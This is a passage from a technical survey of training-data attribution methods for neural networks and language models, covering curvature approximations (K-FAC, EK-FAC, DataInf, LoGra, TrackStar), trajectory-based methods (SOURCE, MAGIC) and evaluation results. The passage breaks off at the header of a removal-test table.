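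The second simplification applies within each layer. Let a be the layer's 1,000 inputs for one example and s the 1,000 slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢsⱼ. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information matrix. This is the average product of pairs of gradient entries when the labels come from the model's own predicted probabilities. The entry for the weights (i, j) and (k, l) is therefore the average of aᵢaₖsⱼsₗ. K-FAC assumes that inputs and slopes are independent, so that

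average of aᵢaₖsⱼsₗ ≈ (average of aᵢaₖ) × (average of sⱼsₗ) = Aᵢₖ × Sⱼₗ

A and S are each 1,000 by 1,000, so together they contain 2 million numbers and fill 8 megabytes, compared with 4 terabytes for the full block. One pass over the training data, or a sample of it, is enough to estimate them.

To apply the inverse, write the gradient of the layer's weights as a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix V, with a row for each input and a column for each output. The corrected gradient is

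A⁻¹ V S⁻¹

Inverting the two factors takes on the order of a billion operations each, whereas inverting the full block would take 10¹⁸. The two matrix products also take about a billion multiplications each. Damping needs a slightly longer calculation, because A and S have to be combined before adding λ:

1. Find the eigenvectors of A and S, with eigenvalues αᵢ and σⱼ. This happens only once.
2. Rewrite V in terms of these eigenvectors, which gives V′ = QᵀVR, where the columns of Q and R are the eigenvectors of A and S.
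3. Divide the entry of V′ in row i and column j by αᵢσⱼ + λ.
4. Multiply by Q on the left and by Rᵀ on the right to return to the original weights.

Repeating this for every layer gives a corrected gradient for the whole model, and its dot product with a training gradient is the influence score. If each example passes through a layer only once, the undamped score for that layer splits into (a_qᵀA⁻¹a_z) × (s_qᵀS⁻¹s_z). This is the last-layer shortcut for gradient products, with A⁻¹ and S⁻¹ correcting the two factors. For text, the gradient sums contributions from many positions, so the score does not split this way.

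### How EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues

The independence assumption fails when unusual inputs also produce unusual slopes. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. Half the examples have inputs (2, 0) and a slope of 1, and the other half have inputs (0, 1) and a slope of 3. The gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the curvatures are 2 and 4.5. In K-FAC, A has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and S is 5, so the estimated curvatures are 10 and 2.5, which reverses their order.

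EK-FAC, which George, Laurent and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along them. In a second pass over the data, it rewrites each gradient as in step 2, squares its entries and averages the squares. These averages replace αᵢσⱼ in step 3. In the example, they are 2 and 4.5, the correct values.

The correction adds a million numbers to the storage for the large layer, bringing the total to 12 megabytes. It doesn't change the eigenvectors, so if the layer's true principal directions don't have K-FAC's structure, EK-FAC uses the wrong directions, even though it divides by the right amount along each one. Like K-FAC, it also ignores interactions between layers.

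### DataInf for low-rank fine-tuning

DataInf, by Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2024), is designed for models fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to them. With a rank of 8, the example layer has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

DataInf treats each layer separately and estimates its curvature by the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI, where gᵢ is the gradient of training example i for that layer. It then replaces the inverse of this average by the average of the inverses. Each of these inverses has a simple formula, so the score needs only dot products:

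(1/λ) × [g(q)·g(z) − average over i of (g(q)·gᵢ)(gᵢ·g(z)) / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)]

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient product. The second subtracts the part that the query and the training example share with other training gradients. DataInf never constructs a curvature matrix, and each gradient for the example layer takes 64 kilobytes.

The risky step in DataInf is averaging the inverses instead of inverting the average. Suppose all gradients have length 1 and point in many perpendicular directions, with 19% of them along one direction and 1% along another, and λ is 0.01. The correct inverse multiplies components along these two directions by 1/(0.19 + 0.01) = 5 and 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50. DataInf multiplies them by about 81 and 99. The overall size doesn't affect the ranking, but the ratio between the two directions falls from 10 to 1.2, which is close to no correction. Kwon and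 colleagues show that their bound on the error grows with the square of the number of parameters in the layer, so they recommend DataInf for LoRA. Whether its rankings are accurate there has to be tested on fine-tuned language models.

### Compressing both sides of the gradient

K-FAC makes the curvature small but leaves the training gradients large. Each takes 4 megabytes for the example layer, so most users recompute them for every batch of queries. LoGra, short for low-rank gradient projection, compresses them first. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) describe it in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*

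LoGra uses the same structure as K-FAC, in which a linear layer's gradient is a sum of products of inputs and slopes. It multiplies the inputs by one small matrix and the slopes by another, reducing each from 1,000 numbers to, say, 64. The products of these compressed lists form a 64-by-64 gradient with 4,096 numbers, so LoGra never has to compute the full gradient. The two projection matrices have 128,000 entries in total, while a TRAK-style projection would need about 4 billion to produce a gradient of the same size. LoGra then averages the products of compressed gradients to estimate the curvature, adds damping, and inverts the resulting matrix of 4,096 rows. The score is the dot product of the query's corrected gradient and the stored training gradient.

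The projection matrices can be random, or they can keep the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's two factors. Either way, LoGra relies on 64 numbers per side to preserve the relevant information. Projecting each side separately is less accurate than using a single large projection. For example, two gradients with the same inputs and perpendicular slopes have a dot product of zero. After compression to 64 numbers per side, the typical error in that dot product is 1/√64, or 12.5%, of the product of the gradients' lengths. A single random projection to the same total size, 4,096 numbers, would have a typical error of 1.6%. Inverting the compressed curvature can magnify such errors, as it can in TRAK.

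Sindlinger and colleagues combine this kind of projection with K-FAC. They multiply each gradient by the inverse square roots of A and S and then compress it, so the correction uses the full layer and only the stored result is small. K-FAC also lets them merge the correction and the projection into two small matrices, which is faster. EK-FAC doesn't allow this because its corrected eigenvalues are not products of one number for A and one for S.

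### TrackStar's three corrections

TrackStar, by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), also compresses gradients from both sides, but it changes the score in ways that depart from the influence function. Its inputs are the gradients of the training examples and queries and the optimiser's running average of squared gradients. Chang and colleagues introduced it in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It processes each gradient in four steps:

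1. It divides each entry by the square root of the optimiser's running average for that parameter. Optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps in the same way, so this brings the gradient closer to the movement that training would make.
2. It compresses the result from both sides.
3. It multiplies the compressed gradient by R^(−1/2), where R is the autocorrelation matrix, the average of each compressed gradient times its own transpose.
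4. It divides the result by its length.

The score is the dot product of the two processed gradients, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. Without step 4, applying R^(−1/2) to both gradients would give the same score as applying R⁻¹ to one of them. The square root matters because TrackStar computes the lengths of both gradients after the correction.

R is a mixture of two matrices, one from the training gradients and one from the queries. If every query has the form "The capital of … is", their gradients share a large component from this wording. Including the queries in R shrinks that component, so the score depends more on what distinguishes one query from another. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an automatic rule for the mixture, which reduces the weight of the 1,000 components in which the queries most exceed the training data. Their own version omits the optimiser correction.

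The autocorrelation matrix can be a poor estimate of curvature because it uses the actual labels, while K-FAC draws labels from the model's predictions. If a model fits a single number to 1, 2 and 6 by minimizing half the squared error, the curvature at the mean is 1, but the average squared gradient is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. For 2.9, 3 and 3.1, the curvature is still 1, but the average squared gradient is about 0.007. The autocorrelation therefore measures how badly the model fits as well as how sharply the loss curves. Step 4, like other cosines, also discards the size of the effect.

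The table compares storage for the layer with 1,000 inputs and outputs. It assumes 200 Arnoldi multiplications with 50 directions kept, a LoRA rank of 8, and compression to 64 numbers per side.

| Method | Curvature | Each training gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton, stored in full | 4 TB | 4 MB |
| Arnoldi | 800 MB while fitting | 200 bytes |
| K-FAC | 8 MB | 4 MB |
| EK-FAC | 12 MB | 4 MB |
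| DataInf | none | 64 KB |
| LoGra | 67 MB | 16 KB |
| TrackStar | 67 MB | 16 KB |

With LoGra and TrackStar, storing the gradients becomes the main burden. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts TrackStar's index for C4, a large collection of web pages, at up to 87 terabytes.

### Does better curvature give better attribution?

A more accurate inverse does not necessarily produce more accurate scores, because the influence formula itself only approximates retraining. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained simple fully connected networks on 1,617 of the 1,797 images in Digits, a set of handwritten digits at 8 by 8 pixels. To compute the LDS for each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained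 50 models on each.

They also measured each inverse's error by applying it to a training gradient, multiplying the result by the exact Hessian, and checking how far the product was from the original gradient. Across training lengths, depths and widths, methods with a smaller error generally had a higher LDS. The exact Hessian did about as well as the Gauss-Newton matrix or better. Next came Gauss-Newton with each layer treated separately, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Adding layers lowered the LDS for every method, while changing the width made less difference.

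Hong and colleagues then divided the change from the exact Hessian to K-FAC into four steps. Each cell gives the step's share of the added error, then its share of the lost LDS, for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

| Step | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4%, 72% | 3%, 19% | 0%, 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to separate layers | 7%, 13% | 13%, 26% | 8%, 47% |
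| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30%, −2% | 27%, 30% | 51%, 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60%, 18% | 58%, 24% | 41%, 39% |

The negative share means the LDS rose slightly. The percentages are shares of a total, so they don't show how much each step lowered the LDS in absolute terms. The methods' scores were also closer together late in training.

The first row fits the theory, since the part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton drops is large when the network's predictions are still far off. After ten epochs, the Gauss-Newton step added only 4% of the approximation error but caused 72% of the loss in LDS, so the size of an approximation error is a poor guide to how much it lowers LDS. In their summary, Hong and colleagues attribute most of the approximation error and most of the lost LDS to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. Their figures support this for the error in most settings, but the step from EK-FAC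 to K-FAC never accounts for more than 46% of the lost LDS.

The results are good evidence for how the methods rank on small, fully connected networks. Hong and colleagues didn't test convolutional networks or transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They also used no damping and ignored directions with an eigenvalue below 0.0001 in absolute value, without testing whether another cutoff would change the results.

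Some improvements to curvature approximations seem to matter little for text. Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC with EK-FAC on a GPT-2-type language model trained on 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured the share of the ten highest-ranked training sentences that contained the grammatical construction in the query. With the correction applied before compression, this share averaged 55.9% for K-FAC and 56.1% for EK-FAC over four constructions. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. This is a retrieval test, so EK-FAC might still predict the effects of retraining better.

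*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) measured the LDS by fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText and retraining it 400 times. EK-FAC scored 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184, a clear difference given confidence intervals of about ±0.015. But EK-FAC used full gradients, while TrackStar compressed them to 1,024 numbers per weight matrix and normalised their lengths, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the curvature estimate.

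### The local Bayesian influence function

Kreer and colleagues avoid inverting a matrix by making many small random changes to the trained model and recording the losses on the training example and the query after each change. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the training example probably helps with the query.

The justification starts from a probability distribution over parameters in which settings with a lower training loss are more likely. The probability of a setting is proportional to e^(−total training loss). Giving example z slightly more weight makes settings with a high loss on z less likely. The resulting change in the average query loss, per unit of added weight, is exactly the negative covariance of the two losses. In the removal convention, the sign reverses:

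score = covariance of (loss on z, loss on the query)

When the distribution is a narrow bell curve around a minimum, the covariance is approximately (1/n) g(q)ᵀH⁻¹g(z), the ordinary influence function. The covariance also includes effects that a straight-line approximation misses. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the distribution is a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 1/3. The ordinary formula gives −2 for the influence of 6 on a query of 1, while the covariance is −1.94. The difference comes from the curvature of the two losses.

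A neural network's full distribution covers many unrelated solutions, so Kreer and colleagues add a penalty of (γ/2) times the squared distance from the trained parameters. The penalty keeps the samples near those parameters and has the same effect as damping. They draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each step of gradient descent. They run several chains from the trained model and compute the loss on every training example and query at each draw.

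The method computes the loss on every training example and query at each draw. For 2,000 draws, 400 training sequences and 18 queries, that is 836,000 loss computations, plus the gradient steps that move the chains. The method works for any differentiable network, whereas EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers. The same draws also give a score for every pair of training and query tokens. However, EK-FAC can reuse its fitted curvature matrix for later queries and this method cannot, so EK-FAC takes less compute when there are many queries.

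#### Results on images and text

Kreer and colleagues tested a ResNet-9 with about 2 million parameters on CIFAR-10, repeating the experiment with five random seeds. Results varied considerably between seeds. The Bayesian scores did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with small training sets and slightly worse with large ones, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. Both did better than gradient similarity and TRAK, although TRAK depends heavily on averaging over models and used only one here.

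These values are not comparable with the LDS values in the TRAK paper. The formula that Kreer and colleagues give correlates predicted and actual losses across queries for each retrained model, whereas the usual LDS correlates them across retrained models for each query. Their version therefore tests whether a method predicts which queries will have a high loss, while the usual one tests whether it predicts how changing the training data affects the loss on a given query.

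On ImageNet, Kreer and colleagues compared the top matches from the Bayesian method and EK-FAC for an Inception network. Both methods ranked the same training image first for three of the four queries shown. They sometimes gave the influence opposite signs, for example when scoring images of oranges for a photograph of a lemon. The comparison included no retraining, so it doesn't show which sign was correct.

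The results on text were worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, on 4,096 sequences from Wikipedia and retrained it on 100 random halves of that data. Even with the best settings from a wide search, the Bayesian method had an LDS of 0.110, below the 0.198 for gradient similarity, which makes no curvature correction. EK-FAC reached 0.221, and its small lead over gradient similarity suggests that curvature added little in this experiment.

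Kreer and colleagues blame the sampling, which is harder to tune for language models. The number of draws also limits accuracy. With 1,000 independent draws, two unrelated losses typically have a correlation of about 0.03, positive or negative, by chance, and successive draws from a chain are not independent. Errors of that size can easily hide the influence of a single sequence among thousands. The sampling settings also determine what the method measures. In the Pythia experiment, the penalty outweighed the loss's curvature in every direction where that curvature was below about 60, which amounts to heavy damping.

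The method's main advantage is its speed on larger models. In a comparison with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models and used the same amount of graphics memory. EK-FAC spent most of its time fitting its factors, which took up 41 gibibytes on disk for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. On that model, the Bayesian scores linked words with their translations and numerals with their spellings, but Kreer and colleagues did not check the scores by retraining. In their conference slides, they list the limits as about 50 million tokens and 3 billion parameters, and say it is still an open question how to choose the settings.

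## Scores that follow the training run

An influence function is computed from the trained parameters, whatever curvature matrix it uses, so it gives the same scores for two models with the same final parameters even if their training differed in data order, optimiser or stopping point. Training history can matter a good deal because most networks stop short of a minimum. An early update changes the gradients at every later step, and those steps may cancel or amplify the update.

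Unrolling accounts for how each update affects later ones, which TracIn leaves out. It treats the training run as one formula, from the starting parameters to the query's loss, and differentiates that formula with respect to the weight of a training example.

### Unrolling two gradient steps

In the TracIn example, the two-parameter model ends at (1.4, −0.3) after the steps on A and B, where the query's loss is 0.405. If training skips A, the step on B starts from (0, 0) instead of (0.2, 0.1) and ends at (1.35, −0.45), where the query's loss is 0.605. So A lowered the final loss by 0.2, a third of its TracIn score of 0.6.

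TracIn overestimates A partly because the step on B makes up for much of A's absence. Skipping A shifts the parameters by ηg(A), which is (−0.2, −0.1). This shift changes B's gradient by H_B times the shift, where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on B. The step on B subtracts η times the changed gradient, so the shift after both steps is

(I − ηH_B) × ηg(A) = (−0.05, −0.15)

This is exactly the difference between the two final parameter settings. Multiplying it by the query's slope at the end of training, (−0.9, −0.9), gives a score of 0.18. The missing 0.02 comes from treating the query's loss as a straight line.

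TracIn drops the factor I − ηH_B. It also uses the query's gradient at the step on A, when the query's loss was steeper.

| Method | Score for A |
|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.60 |
| Query's final gradient, without the factor | 0.27 |
| Unrolling | 0.18 |
| GradDot at the final parameters, times η | −0.41 |
| Actual effect of skipping A | 0.20 |

The order of the data can change the sign of A's influence. If the step on B comes first, training ends with a query loss of 1.088, and skipping A lowers it to 0.605. A is harmful in this order because the model already predicts too high a value for A, and the step on A lowers the query's prediction as well.

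In a longer run, the shift caused by leaving z out of step t passes through one such factor for every later step:

score = η g(q)ᵀ (I − ηH_last) … (I − ηH_next) g(z)

The query's gradient is computed at the final parameters, z's gradient at the parameters from step t, and each Hessian at the parameters and batch from its own step. With batches of b examples, the score is divided by b. If training used an example several times, its score is the sum over those uses. Computing the product from left to right starts with the query's gradient and works backwards through training, so it requires the parameters from every step. For a model with 124 million parameters, saving them for 10,000 steps takes about 5 terabytes.

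### How SOURCE shortens the calculation

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, introduced SOURCE, a method that needs only a few checkpoints. As far as they knew, no one had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. SOURCE divides training into a few segments, such as early, middle and late, and assumes that the Hessian, z's gradient and the learning rate stay constant at their average values within each segment.

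With constant values, the long product becomes a power. Along a direction with curvature σ, each step multiplies an existing shift by 1 − ησ, so about e^(−ηKσ) of it remains after K steps. Removing z also creates new shifts during the segment. These add up to

(1/n) × (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ × (z's average gradient along that direction)

The table shows both effects for a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

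| Curvature σ | Share of an earlier shift that survives | Multiplier for new shifts | Influence function's multiplier, 1/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 1,000 |

In steep directions, the segment erases earlier shifts and SOURCE agrees with the influence function. In flat directions, earlier shifts remain, and the multiplier for new ones can't exceed ηK, here 10, because the segment ends before the parameters can move further. This is how SOURCE accounts for early stopping. The multiplier behaves much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), so unrolling also suggests a value for the damping constant, which users of influence functions otherwise have to guess.

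SOURCE multiplies the new shift from each segment by the surviving share for every later segment, then adds up the results. It uses EK-FAC for the average Hessians because EK-FAC supplies the eigenvalues the formula needs. It estimates the average effect over random batch orders, so it ignores the order within a segment but keeps the order of the segments. For models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the formula includes the optimiser's rescaling of each parameter. In this case, SOURCE simplifies the curvature further to compute the exponential.

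The method requires the computation of one EK-FAC influence function for each checkpoint, and the experiments used three or six checkpoints. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment, so it needs that computation only once per segment. As Bae and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption of constant gradients and curvature could fail badly when a large transformer is learning from scratch. Using more segments would reduce this error but require more computation.

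### SOURCE on images and text

The SOURCE experiments apply one LDS protocol to tables, images and text. For each task, Bae and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained at least five models on each. They then compared scores from a single model with averages over ten. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing, on which they trained a fully connected network:

| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
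|---|---|---|
| Last-layer similarity, cosine | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

HYDRA is an earlier unrolling method that sets every Hessian to zero, like the second row of the table for example A. Its low LDS suggests the factor that TracIn leaves out matters in practice. Averaging over ten models helps TRAK and EK-FAC much more than it helps TracIn and HYDRA. The last two barely improve, so most of their error is systematic rather than noise.

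SOURCE's lead over EK-FAC may not come entirely from following the training run. The EK-FAC influence functions used a damping constant of only 10⁻⁸, while SOURCE's formula limits the contribution of flat directions much more strongly. But using several segments usually gave a higher LDS than using one, so following the run does seem to help.

The text models were BERT classifiers for three tasks and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. With one model, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. With ten models, it came first on every task except CIFAR-10, an image dataset. TRAK is missing from the GPT-2 comparison because it had no public implementation for language modelling.

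The gaps were largest where the influence formula's assumptions fail most clearly. In one test, Bae and colleagues gave 30% of the Fashion-MNIST images random labels and trained for only three epochs. In another, they trained a network on digits at four angles, then at a fifth, and asked how the earlier data affected the final model. An influence function cannot separate the two stages. In such settings, SOURCE with one model typically did better than the other methods with ten.

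Removal tests gave a similar result. Bae and colleagues chose 100 test images that five trained models all classified correctly, deleted the highest-scoring training images for each, and retrained three times. Deleting the images that SOURCE ranked highest caused more misclassifications than deleting those that the other methods ranked highest. This was also true on CIFAR-10, where SOURCE did not have the best LDS with ten models.

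No method did well on neural networks when the subsets left out just one training example. The LDS fell sharply for all of them, probably because noise between runs hides such small effects. Linear models solved exactly have no such noise, and for them influence functions did best when only one example was missing.

### When the solver is the problem

Another cause of the weak results on CIFAR-10 is error in calculating the inverse. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the influence formula and improved only this calculation. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it with LiSSA-style steps, each rescaled by the EK-FAC inverse so that flat directions converge faster. It usually converged within 200 steps, while LiSSA alone can need thousands.

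On CIFAR-10, influence functions averaged over several models had an LDS of 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA. Both scores come from the same retrained models, so noise in the retraining can't explain the lower score. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to convolutional layers, for which EK-FAC needs extra assumptions, including that the slopes at different positions in an image are uncorrelated.

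On GPT-2 and WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC with ten models. That is close to the 0.45 for the fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and well above the 0.25 for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The type of layer seems to affect EK-FAC's score more than whether the data are images or text, though three datasets with different LDS ceilings aren't enough to establish this.

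ASTRA can also improve SOURCE by solving for the new shift in each segment more accurately. It raised the LDS in almost every setting that Wang and colleagues tried. They traced the gains to flat directions, and found that the LDS dropped when they kept only the steep ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Stopping an iterative solver after J steps of size α has nearly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, which suppresses the flat directions most. Methods that keep only the steepest directions, such as Arnoldi, may also lose accuracy because they discard the flat ones.

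### MAGIC differentiates the whole run

SOURCE approximates the derivative of the training run, and MAGIC computes it exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example a weight of 1 and treat the query's loss as a function of all the weights. The slope of this function with respect to an example's weight is that example's influence. The calculation runs backwards through training:

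1. Train the model and save some of its states. A state contains the parameters and, for optimisers such as Adam, the running averages.
2. Compute the slope of the query's loss with respect to the final state.
3. Go back one step. Record how the weights of the examples in that batch affect the query's loss through the step, then convert the slope for the later state into a slope for the earlier one.
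4. Repeat until the start of training and add up each example's contributions.

Saving every state would take too much storage, so MAGIC saves only a few and recomputes the others as needed. For T training steps, the number of saved states grows as log T and the total computation as T log T.

The derivative is useful only if the output changes smoothly when the weights change. Standard training often doesn't meet this condition, so a user may have to change the network or optimiser settings. Alternatively, the user can start the calculation after a few hundred training steps, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

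#### What MAGIC predicts

MAGIC explains one particular training run, an approach Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution. To test it, they delete a random share of the training data and retrain with everything else unchanged, including the starting parameters and the order of the batches. Most LDS tests average over random seeds instead.

With 1% of the data deleted, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, while the baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the task was to predict the loss on exam questions after LoRA fine-tuning on instructions. MAGIC scored 0.97, and the baselines did no better than chance. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, MAGIC again scored close to 1 for small deletions. Across the three settings, the baselines often scored below 0.4. The comparison did not include TracIn.

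MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, while TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions were wrong by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's LDS fell as the share of training data deleted grew towards 20%, as expected of a linear approximation.

These results show that a first-order estimate can be very accurate for text as well as images, so linearising does not have to produce the low scores that other methods get. TRAK and EK-FAC may still be useful on language models, because they estimate something closer to an average over runs, and the effect of a 1% deletion on one run may differ greatly from its average effect. Ilyas and Engstrom also tested only random deletions, so there is no direct evidence on how well MAGIC's highest-scoring examples would do in a removal test.

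#### Why the cost per query matters

MAGIC's backward pass starts from the query's slope, so each new query needs a new pass through the entire training run. Each pass takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes for CIFAR-10 on one data-centre graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for a single query, but they can reuse most of that work, so their total time stays roughly constant as queries are added. MAGIC therefore stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. A typical LDS test has 2,000 queries, which would take MAGIC about 500 hours.

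Fine-tuning runs are short enough for MAGIC to explain a few important outputs. For a large model's pretraining, explaining one output would take several times as much compute as the pretraining itself. Averaging over seeds, to estimate the effect on a typical run, would multiply the compute again.

### Where the remaining errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied the errors of methods that follow the training run. They left one example out of one update, kept everything else the same, and measured the change in the final loss. They found three sources of error: a formula that doesn't match the actual training procedure, the method's approximations, and small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware.

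The most important mismatch was the optimiser. Common unrolling formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most current models train with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so removing an example also changes later updates through those averages. Because the squared gradients enter the denominator of each update, the effect of removing an example is no longer a simple shift in the parameters. AdamW-influence, the correction by Deng and colleagues, therefore changes the gradient and follows the effect through the parameters and both averages. The computation it needs grows with the length of the run at the same rate as the uncorrected method's.

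The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for models trained with AdamW. Alpaca is a set of instructions with answers.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
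| | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The correction helped in every row, and lower learning rates always gave higher correlations. Text was not consistently harder than images. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the corrected scores were more accurate for GPT-2 than for either image network. But Llama, the largest model, had correlations of only 0.276 and 0.342 at its two higher learning rates, even though those rates were far lower than the other models' rates. The models differ in size and starting point, so the table can't isolate the effect of data type.

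On the fully connected network, most of the error left after the correction came from estimating how the parameters moved, and very little from treating the query's loss as linear. Each training step adds some error, so scores are more accurate for examples used late in training. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the measured errors, so an engineer could use it to flag unreliable scores.

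Some researchers recommend choosing training data by predicting an example's effect only a limited number of steps ahead. Scores with a short horizon often selected data at least as well as scores that followed the run to its end. The best horizon was longer when the learning rate was lower.

### When only the final model is available

People who download a published model usually don't have its checkpoints, batch order or optimiser settings, so they can't use any of these methods. Without that history, they can't measure how much a training example contributed to the model. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that users should instead measure how sensitive the final model is to the example.

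The proposed standard is to continue training from the final parameters twice, once on all the data and once without example z, and compare the query's loss after each run. Repeating this with different batch orders and averaging the differences reduces the noise. The run on all the data is needed because a model that hasn't finished training would change even with z included.

In the earlier example of estimating the mean of 100 numbers, finishing training without the 6 raises the estimate by 0.47. Finishing with all the numbers raises it by 0.5, so removing the 6 changes the final estimate by −0.03.

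Wei and colleagues show that several familiar scores approximate this difference when the further training is short. Replacing the training loss with a straight line, plus a penalty for moving away from the present parameters, gives GradDot. Replacing it with a quadratic leads to the damped influence function, with an extra term for unfinished models:

(H + λI)⁻¹ × (g(z) + H_z Δ)

H_z is the Hessian of the loss on z, and Δ is the parameter change from further training on all the data. Standard influence functions leave out H_z Δ. For the 100 numbers without damping, the standard formula gives −0.035, and including H_z Δ corrects this to −0.030.

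In experiments on tabular, image and text data, first-order scores such as GradDot sometimes closely matched the results of further training, but the match worsened as training continued. Influence functions were steadier, but never as accurate as the first-order scores at their best.

SOURCE's formula could explain the first-order result. After very few steps, the multiplier (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ is close to ηK in every direction, so a gradient product is nearly correct. After many steps, the multiplier approaches 1/σ, and curvature matters. By the same reasoning, influence functions should become more accurate as training continues. Their lower peak suggests that other errors limit them, perhaps in the curvature estimate. This gives some reason to prefer a gradient product for a short round of further training on a downloaded model. The result is much weaker evidence about retraining from scratch,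 because an example can be important early in training and have little effect on the finished model.

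## Reliability in text classification

Most of the experiments so far used images, and making a pixel slightly brighter doesn't change what an image shows. A language model reads a sentence as a sequence of tokens, and one extra token such as "not" can reverse the meaning. Two sentences can therefore have opposite labels even though they share nearly all their words. Sentences can also make the same point without having any words in common.

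The model looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of trainable numbers per token. In BERT-Base, the table holds about 23 million of the model's 110 million parameters. A sentence uses only the rows for its own tokens, so nearly all of its gradient for the table is zero. Its gradients for later layers are much denser, because every sentence uses the same weights there.

Text classifiers also usually start from a pretrained model, so some predictions barely depend on the fine-tuning examples being scored. In *IAEval*, Gu, Shen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five models on 100 random examples each and excluded every query that at least four of them got right. Removal tests are not very informative for such queries, because removing almost any group of examples would probably leave the prediction unchanged.

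### Comparing similarity with gradients

In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) asked whether representation similarity could replace influence functions for text. They fine-tuned BERT on two tasks. The first, SST-2, is to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and has 6,920 training sentences. The second, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They used 10,000 of the MNLI sentence pairs.

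Computing influence functions for BERT's top five layers took about five minutes per query on a 2015 graphics processor, and LiSSA became less stable with each added layer. Using only the last layer took less than 0.01 seconds, and computing representation similarity took less than 0.0001 seconds. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore used last-layer scores for most of their tests.

They first computed rank correlations between the methods' scores for 100 queries and 500 training examples. Influence functions agreed closely with GradDot, and their cosine form with GradCos. Last-layer influence functions also agreed closely with those for five layers. Similarity scores correlated only modestly with gradient-based ones.

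In the removal test, the model was retrained for each of 50 queries without that query's 50 or 500 highest-scoring training examples. The table gives the average change in the probability of the class the model originally predicted.

| Score | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
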